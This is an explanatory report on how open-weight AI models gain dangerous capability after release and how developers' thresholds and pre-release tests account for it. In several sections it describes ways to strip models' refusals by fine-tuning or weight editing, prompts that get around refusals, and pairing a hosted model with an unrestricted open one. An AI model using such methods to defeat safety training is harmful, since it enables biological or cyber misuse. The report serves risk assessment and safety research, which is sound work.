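# How dangerous-capability thresholds for open-weight AI models shift over time

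## What a capability threshold is, and why open weights make its movement matter

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, written down in advance, at which an AI developer or a law requires safeguards on a model or forbids its release. The companies that build the most advanced models began publishing such thresholds in 2023, chiefly for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. They test a new model before release, and if it falls below the threshold, they can offer it to the public with ordinary precautions. Some developers publish the model itself for anyone to download, usually arguing that it is not yet capable enough to be dangerous. The copies stay in circulation for years, during which people find better ways of using them, rival models get stronger and developers revise their thresholds. A model that was below the threshold one year may exceed it the next,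 or remain below it only because someone has raised the threshold.

### What publishing the weights changes

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model does useful work. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests and get answers through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, and cannot recall them afterwards.

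A developer that hosts its model keeps a good deal of control over it. It can filter requests and answers, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Because every user goes through its servers, it can also monitor for misuse, close accounts, and withdraw the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that company's thresholds, rates biological and cyber misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably come first, somebody will notice, and the developer can take the model offline.

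That reassurance does not apply to published weights. The developer has no record of what people ask a downloaded model and no accounts to ban. It can stop offering the download, which the UK AI Security Institute thinks may still slow the spread, or release a safer successor in the hope that people switch, but existing copies keep working. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Researchers have designed training methods to resist such tampering, but according to the Institute, a few dozen examples and a few minutes' work are enough to defeat current versions. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper puts the number of open models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed at 7,000.

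Developers still have serious reasons to publish weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab defends its decision to release a model called Inkling by arguing that open weights distribute AI development widely and let outsiders inspect and revise the choices a developer made in training. The lab also concedes that release is irreversible. Any precautions therefore have to come before release, and most large developers set theirs out in a safety framework.

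### Safety frameworks and the thresholds in them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes its capability thresholds, its tests and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections needed at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. As GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level.

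Other companies followed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. Lawmakers have since built on the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe in it how they define their thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice are expected to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

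The thresholds are written descriptions of what a model can do. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each field it tracks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not deploy such a model without strong safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold for systems that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain weapons capable of catastrophic damage and to use them.

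In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems without human involvement. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The prescribed response is to halt further development until OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards.

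Deciding whether a model has crossed a written threshold takes some interpretation. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs those scores with the other evidence and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies. People can agree about the scores and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the company's High level for cybersecurity vague and objects that it depends on whether a model automates attacks, because models might make human attackers far more effective well before they can automate attacks.

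Most of these documents are written with hosted models in mind. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include measures to prevent theft of the weights, which make little sense for weights a developer intends to publish. OpenAI lists three safeguards against malicious users: the model reliably refuses their requests, monitoring catches them in time, and only trusted people get access. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor or vet users, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals. The developer can then argue only that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm.

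Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights of an existing model can call for a new assessment, and tests before such a release should include fine-tuning, as they did for its gpt-oss models. Practice elsewhere varies widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of rules and practice in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

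### A judgement that has to last

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows what a developer can do while it still holds the weights. On 7 August, before any public release, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored everything the model did as an agent. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After more testing, the company concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

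Suppose the August tests had understated Astra's capabilities and OpenAI had put the model on its servers with light protection. OpenAI could still have retested it in October, then tightened the filters, limited access to vetted users or switched the model off. A developer that has published a model's weights can run the same tests in October, but it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

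So a one-time assessment of an open-weight model has to hold for as long as people use the weights, even against methods that nobody had thought of at the time of testing. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because the software and techniques around models keep improving.

### Four changes that go by one name

People mean different things when they say a threshold "shifts", and notation helps separate these meanings. The notation assumes a single scale on which a higher score means greater dangerous capability. The scale is only an aid to reasoning, because no real test provides one and the thresholds quoted above are not numbers.

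| Symbol | Meaning | Who can change it after release |
|---|---|---|
| M | The score that testers measured at release | Nobody; it is a record of one test |
| A(t) | Reachable capability: the most a skilled user can get from the weights at date t, with the tools and methods then available | Anyone who improves the tools, the methods or the weights |
| L(t) | The threshold in force at date t | The developer or lawmaker who wrote it |
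| R(t) | The score of the reference model, if the threshold compares the candidate with other models | Any developer who releases something stronger |

The release rule requires M to be below L(0), the threshold on the day of release. But safety depends on whether A(t) stays below a level at which the model could do severe harm.

M may have been too low from the start because testers failed to draw out everything the weights could already do. The amount by which M fell below A(0) is the elicitation gap. In this case, people have learned more about the model, but the model has not changed. Alternatively, the tests may have been accurate, and A(t) rose afterwards because users trained the model further or built better software around it.

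The developer may also rewrite L(t). Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and the July 2026 version is the ninth since September 2023. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework to reflect the capabilities of future models. A revision can tighten a threshold, loosen it, or leave it unchanged, so the number of versions does not show which way the threshold has moved.

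R(t) matters only for relative thresholds, which compare a candidate model with other models available at the time. A fixed threshold is a particular ability or harm, regardless of what other models can do. OpenAI's biological threshold is fixed even though it contains a comparison, because the comparison is always with the tools of 2021. Thinking Machines Lab used a relative threshold for Inkling when it asked mainly whether the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. A policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026 also measures candidates against the strongest models of the day, as ChinaTechNews reported in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). When R(t) rises, a relative threshold rises with it, even if the threshold's wording stays the same.

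In a hypothetical case, a developer has a fixed threshold of 60 and its new model scores 45, so it publishes the weights with a safety margin of 15 points. Its testers had missed 8 points of capability, however, so the model could already reach 53 on release day. Over the next two years, users gain another 12 points through better tools and further training. The model can now reach 65, five points over the threshold, although the release followed the rules and the threshold never moved.

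Neither problem would have been enough alone. With the testing error and no later gains the model stays at 53, and with the gains and no testing error it gets to 57. The margin had to cover both:

L(0) − M ≥ [A(0) − M] + [A(t) − A(0)]

The left side is 15 and the right side is 8 + 12 = 20. A developer that had foreseen this would not have published anything that scored above 40. But it would have had to estimate both terms on the right before release, and the second depends on work that other people do later.

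If the developer then raises its threshold to 70, the weights at 65 fall below it again, but their capabilities have not changed. In practice, the new threshold affects the next model, since a candidate measured at 66 now passes when it would have failed before. Lowering the threshold to 50 would likewise stop the next candidate but would not bring back the weights already published.

A relative threshold produces the same result in a different way. If the rule is "no stronger than the best open model available" and that model scored 60 at the time of release, the threshold started at 60. When its successor scores 70 two years later, the threshold rises to match, and the candidate at 66 passes.

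Only the last two changes, the rewritten L(t) and the rising R(t), are movements of a threshold. The 12 points that users gained raised the model's ability while the threshold stayed fixed. The 8 points that testers missed were already part of that ability, so finding them changed only what people knew. Better testing can close this elicitation gap, and a wider margin can allow for later gains, but neither prevents a developer from rewriting its rule.

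A developer can also leave the threshold unchanged but relax the safeguards required for models that cross it. OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause lets it lower its required safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. L(t) then stays the same, but a model with a given score can be released with weaker safeguards.

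The scale also leaves out how much harm a model with a given score can do. A model that finds software flaws is a serious threat while the flaws are unpatched, and a smaller one after defenders have used similar models to find and fix them. Thinking Machines Lab similarly argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world prepares, and that its developer might then have grounds to release the weights. The risk can also grow if attackers learn to use a model faster than defenders patch flaws. A score of 65 may therefore represent more danger in one year than in another, so a threshold defined by ability can become too strict or too lax even if no one changes it.

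## How released weights gain ability

A model's weights determine how it responds to a given text. Without altering the weights, users can change which text the model receives, what happens to the commands it writes, and how many times they ask it the same thing. They can also train a copy further, which does alter the weights, or have the model work with a newer one. Each of these changes can raise the model's reachable capability, A(t).

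*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more likely to produce behaviour it could already produce from training that widens the range of behaviour it can produce. Testers can find ability that the weights already contain, but they can only estimate what outsiders will add later with their own data and computing power.

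### Tools and scaffolding

By itself, a language model only produces text. Scaffolding is software that acts on that text. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model outputs a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. More elaborate scaffolds also store notes from earlier steps, split a task among several copies of the model, or make the model test its work before submitting it.

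Scaffolding does not change the model's weights, so it only brings out ability the model already has. Still, a model with tools can do things that the same model cannot do without them, such as running a program to see where it fails. Scaffolding mostly takes a programmer's time. Anyone with modest technical skill can download a good scaffold for free, but improving on it takes experience and a lot of trial and error.

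The choice of scaffold strongly affected how well models from 2024 performed. SWE-bench tests models on fixing real faults in published software, and its public ranking has many entries in which different teams ran the same model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares these entries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model, appears with nine scaffolds. It solved 168 of the 500 problems with the weakest and 317 with the strongest, a gap of 29.8 percentage points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites similar figures for the same model, 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

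The median gap for models with at least two scaffolds was smaller, at 15.6 points. Chance and unrecorded changes probably explain part of that gap, because five pairings of scaffold and model appear more than once, at different dates, and their scores differ by a median of 5.4 points. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds also overstates what users can gain after release, because a careful developer does not test with the worst scaffold.

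Overall scores can also understate the effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score. Someone who tries several scaffolds and keeps whatever works can therefore solve more tasks than the best single score suggests.

### More computing power for each task

Models read and write text in tokens, units about as long as a short word, and every token takes some computing power. A user can use more computing power by letting one attempt run longer, so the model can explore and correct mistakes. The user can instead make many separate attempts, or collect many answers and choose among them by majority vote or with a second model as judge. Most of this takes little skill, since longer or repeated attempts need only a higher limit or a few extra lines of code. Because the weights stay the same, the extra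 computing power only reveals what they can already do.

The gain from repeated attempts follows from simple arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 60 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A test that allows only one attempt would record a model that almost always fails, even though a user willing to run it 20 times would probably succeed.

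Repeated attempts help only a user who can tell which one succeeded. Someone with 20 answers and no way to check them has to pick one at random, and that pick is right 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Hackers can often tell whether an attempt worked, because they either get in or don't. A laboratory procedure may take weeks to check, and each failure uses up materials.

Repeated attempts help only if the target allows them. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own machine, from targets that keep a record of earlier attempts. A login page may lock the account after several failures, so k, the number of attempts, is effectively 1.

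A model's repeated attempts at a task are also rarely independent, because it tends to make the same mistakes each time. Suppose a model averages 5% on a set of 100 tasks because it always solves five and never solves the rest. If it attempts each task twenty times, it will still solve only five.

Real results fall between this case and the formula. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long run of a hosted model with ten runs a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, switching to ten runs raised the share of problems solved at least once only from 67% to 70%. If each short run had had even a 20% chance on every problem, ten independent runs would have solved 89%, so the models must have had almost no chance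 on some problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ten runs raised the share from 42% to 61%, but a user could benefit only by knowing which of the ten answers was right.

Letting models work longer has brought large gains on hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI raised the limit on its own tests to 50 million tokens, and the security company Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 steps. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. The cost is still small. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so 20 such runs would cost around $200.

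In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. Lyptus Research found a similar jump for one hosted model, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The task length for that model rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its limit went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

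Open-weight models also perform better with larger budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges. It solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per challenge and 86.4% with $2.10. On another test, in which models investigate past attacks using an organisation's security records, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the model's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. AISI likewise suspects that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes.

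As token prices fall, users can get more out of a released model even if its weights and the methods for using it stay the same. AISI points out that budgets that are prohibitive today become affordable as tokens get cheaper. If success rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of tokens, then each time the price halves, a user with the same budget can buy twice as many tokens and get that increase again.

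### Further training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of a task done well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. When these techniques required fine-tuning, it typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

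The skill needed to modify a released model varies with the model and the job. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, sort the people who might modify or misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made software and do not change the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. A few well-resourced groups have data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. Only one team has to do the difficult work, because everyone else can download the modified model once that team has published it.

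Supervised fine-tuning gives a model new ability when the examples contain knowledge it never had, such as a subject that its developer left out of the training data. If the examples show only things the model can already do, fine-tuning makes it do them more often.

Wei and colleagues ran an experiment close to the second extreme. They trained a model on 33 of its own successful attempts at hacking challenges, and it then did better on challenges it had not seen. Training longer on the same examples made the model's answers more alike, which lowered its success over many attempts. Gains from training and gains from repeated attempts therefore do not simply add up.

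Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning needs no worked examples. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This requires many tasks that a program can score, enough computing power for all the attempts, and engineers who can keep training stable.

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning achieves. Some think it mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. If so, training should raise the model's average score much more than its best result over many attempts, because the model could already find the same solutions before training.

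Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) offers evidence against that view. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, further trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on a large collection of mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks, during which both the average score and the best score over several attempts rose. Cursor concludes that the model was reaching more correct solutions as well as repeating familiar ones. The original model might still have found the same solutions with far more attempts.

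That possibility may matter little in practice. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts technically has the ability, but few users could run and check that many attempts. Training that raises the success rate to one in two makes the ability usable. Few groups could repeat Cursor's project, which ran on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, but if such a group published its weights, anyone could use the result.

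### Help from newer models

A newer model can improve an older one by writing examples for it to learn from. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model from 2023 that was trained on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a range of tests, and the extra training took about 2.5% of the computing power already spent on the model. Because the method requires a stronger teacher, the strongest model in the world cannot gain this way on the day of its release, but it can a year later, when stronger models exist.

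A newer model can also help an older one by choosing among its answers, planning its work or writing its scaffolding. Choosing is valuable when answers can't be checked automatically. McFadyen and colleagues found that models sometimes reach a correct answer and then replace it with a wrong one. In a small pilot, having a model select from the submitted answers recovered much of that loss on some tests.

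It is hard to credit such gains to the older model because the newer one may be doing the important part. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments for that reason. Anyone who can get a stronger model to carry out an attack doesn't need the older one.

Stronger hosted models often refuse. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the hosted Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, while DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. An attacker might therefore ask a hosted model for harmless-looking help, such as general programming advice, and use an open-weight model that does not refuse for the rest.

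### Putting a size on the gains

To compare techniques that improve different abilities, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into the extra training needed to match it. They start with a model trained with an amount of computing power C and measure its score after adding the technique. They then estimate C′, the computing power needed to reach the same score by training alone. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the technique raises the score on that test as much as training with five times the computing power would.

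Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
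| Running a model as an agent that plans, acts and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on one maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Learning from a stronger model | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on may have favoured tests that suited each technique. A high ratio can also mean that more training barely helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, so multiplying the figures together would probably overstate the total gain.

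The 2023 estimates are also dated, because they describe models released without most of these techniques. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so a user who downloads a current model already has those gains. The estimates indicate how much ability a model can gain after release if its developer has not already applied the techniques.

Wei and colleagues measured gains directly in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. They took 90 challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students, using 54 for practice and 36 for the test. Their imagined attacker had eight hours on one H100, a chip for training and running AI models, which cost less than $36. The attacker could not use outside knowledge or a stronger model.

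The study compared five methods. An attacker could make repeated attempts, allow more steps in each attempt, have the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure, train the model on its own successes, or have it redesign its scaffold. The unmodified system solved 58% of the test challenges with one attempt of up to 20 steps. The best result within the budget was above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Rewriting the instructions worked best, and repeated attempts and extra steps also helped considerably. Training and scaffold redesign used more of the budget before they brought any benefit. An attacker with only one chance at a target could gain much less, because repeated attempts and rewritten instructions both depend on being able to fail and try again.

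The size of the gain depends a lot on the starting point. The 58% came from single attempts, but Wei and colleagues list official model reports from 2024 and 2025 in which testers allowed 10, 12 or 30 attempts. A developer that allowed that many would already have counted much of the improvement before release. The study still shows that spending $36 made a single-attempt score badly out of date, at least for one model on fairly easy tasks.

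### Whether recent models still gain as much

Scaffolding now seems to matter less for the strongest open-weight models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 642 programming problems, running each model with three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the share of problems solved and, in brackets, the number solved out of the 51 hardest.

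| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) | 7.5 points |

A scaffold can add little to a model that already scores 96%, but the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also varied little between scaffolds on the hardest problems. Inkling gained most from a change of scaffold, but its lowest score came with Pi rather than the simplest scaffold, and the best scaffold beat the simplest by only 1.7 points. The choice of scaffold had a larger effect on token use, and Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved problem with Pi as with mini-swe-agent.

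The spread in scores between scaffolds has narrowed for hosted models too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench with a minimal scaffold and 77.6% with a full-featured one. Its developer reported 80.9%. *AgencyBench* (2026) is an exception. It reports that the open-weight GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 improved by 10.6% and 8.6% after a change of scaffold, though on only ten scenarios.

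The most likely explanation is that developers now train their models heavily using reinforcement learning with tools, so the models have already learned to plan and check their work. OpenAI also found that extra scaffolding did little to improve its gpt-oss models. Inkling's results are a reason not to assume the same of every recent model.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefit less from being run many times but usually reach higher scores when a single run gets a large token budget. AISI estimates that progress on its hacking tasks over the past year looks about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A developer that tests each new model with the same modest token limit may therefore miss more ability each time.

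Most evidence on newer models comes from hosted ones, and one open-weight result is less dramatic. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 up to 100 million tokens for a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, it kept pace with the hosted Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. If planning was the obstacle, better scaffolding might still remove it. AISI also says the model's scores are probably slightly low because it did no special elicitation.

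Measuring A(t) directly would require retesting one open-weight model every few months with the best tools available at the time, which none of these studies does. Comparing scaffolds at a single date is a substitute, but it misses gains from methods that haven't been invented yet.

Higher scores may also not lead to more harm. Nearly all the gains above come from programming, mathematics and hacking exercises, where a program can check the answer and a failed attempt has few consequences. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Biological work is likely to benefit less than hacking from repeated attempts and reinforcement learning, since both methods need quick and reliable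 feedback. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on such feedback, so we can infer little from these results about what it could add in biology.

A newer open-weight model may also overtake an older one before the older one's gains matter. Replacing the model can improve performance as much as years of work on scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that one scaffold scored 49.0% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. New open-weight models also arrive quickly. In AISI's hacking tests, the leading open-weight models from spring and summer 2026 matched the best hosted models of four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Someone who wants the most capable model without safeguards would usually do better to download the latest one than to spend months improving an old one.

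This argument depends on developers continuing to publish stronger models. If they began to withhold them as too dangerous, the older weights would remain the best available, and every later improvement to those weights would raise the highest capability openly available. A weaker model can also stay attractive to someone who needs many attempts if it is cheaper to run. A full-length run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many scaffolds and training methods that people develop on old weights will also work on new ones, so the same effort raises the reachable capability of several releases at once.

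## Testing for the worst case before release

Before publishing weights, a developer needs its test score, M, to come as close as possible to A(0), the most that a skilled user could get from the weights on release day. The elicitation gap is whatever the testers miss. If users discover six months after a release that a model can do something dangerous, that ability counts toward the gap only if their method already existed on release day.

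Testing the model as shipped gives only a lower bound on A(0), because a model that has the ability may still fail if it refuses, lacks a tool, runs out of tokens or needs a little more training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on long written questions about biological threats. As released, the model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After they trained it further, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

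A test before release has to account for further training that others could do afterwards. UK AISI points out that auditors who only send a model questions and read its answers cannot assess the risk from modified versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

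### Removing the refusals

The cheapest worst-case test strips out a model's refusals and asks the dangerous questions again. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that does this and compares the model before and after. Ideally they would have used realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such collection, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They multiply two numbers that are easier to get:

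effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of right answers on harmless multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. To keep refusals from lowering it, the software uses the answer letter the model rates most probable, even if the model would have declined to reply. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with. The safety gap is the rise in the product of accuracy and the compliance rate once the refusals are removed.

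Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Accuracy in biology rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with up to 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the product of accuracy and compliance would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest.

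The researchers found that the safety gap grows with model size in both the Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. As released, nearly all the Llama models score close to zero regardless of size, because refusals hide their capabilities. A developer that tested only the released versions would see little difference in danger between a model that fits on a phone and one that needs a rack of servers.

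The method used to remove refusals also affects the test result. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests removed the refusals but usually lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 30 percentage points. A second method, which edits the weights directly without training, left quality almost unchanged. A tester who used only fine-tuning might therefore mistake damage from the fine-tuning for a weakness in the original model.

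The measure is crude because guessing raises the score. With four answers to choose from, a model with no relevant knowledge would get 25% right, so it would score 0.24 if it complied with 95% of requests. The product will also overstate the danger if a model answers dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones, a limitation Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly for a developer, removing refusals barely changed accuracy. The toolkit shows what a model will do with the knowledge it has, but estimating how much more someone could teach it takes a larger experiment.

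### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such an experiment before it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The larger model, as shipped, had scored below OpenAI's High level in every field the company tracks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two further questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models as a group.

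Wallace and colleagues imagined the attacker as a skilled team with good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but without the ability to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they fine-tuned gpt-oss in two ways, using the training system behind OpenAI's own reasoning models.

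The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on a general science test. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in each field.

In biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while working through a problem. They used public and internal biology questions, along with a new set of laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. Early experiments had shown that the model trailed human experts most at finding such errors, so the researchers gave it extra training in that skill.

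The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. It had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser that could not open sites containing solutions. The researchers reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five emulated computer networks, where a model has to chain several steps to complete an attack.

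For comparison, they chose OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune these last three, and used specially worded prompts to get around the models' refusals.

### What the tests found

In biology the fine-tuned model beat experts at some kinds of question and fell short of them at others.

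| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that people mostly learn through hands-on work | 80% for the experts' most common answer, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%, or 42% for the median expert | Below both |
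| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss model came close to o3. In experiments on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which covers the released version, o3 also scores higher on tacit knowledge, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

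Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Majority voting among many answers did not help.

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. With 12 attempts per challenge, the trained model finished three points below o3 on the professional set, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on any of the emulated networks unaided. Because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, as the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and what it found helped in only 4%.

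The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and a scaffold in which the model proposed several next commands and chose the best. Neither added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools, or dropping a promising approach too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

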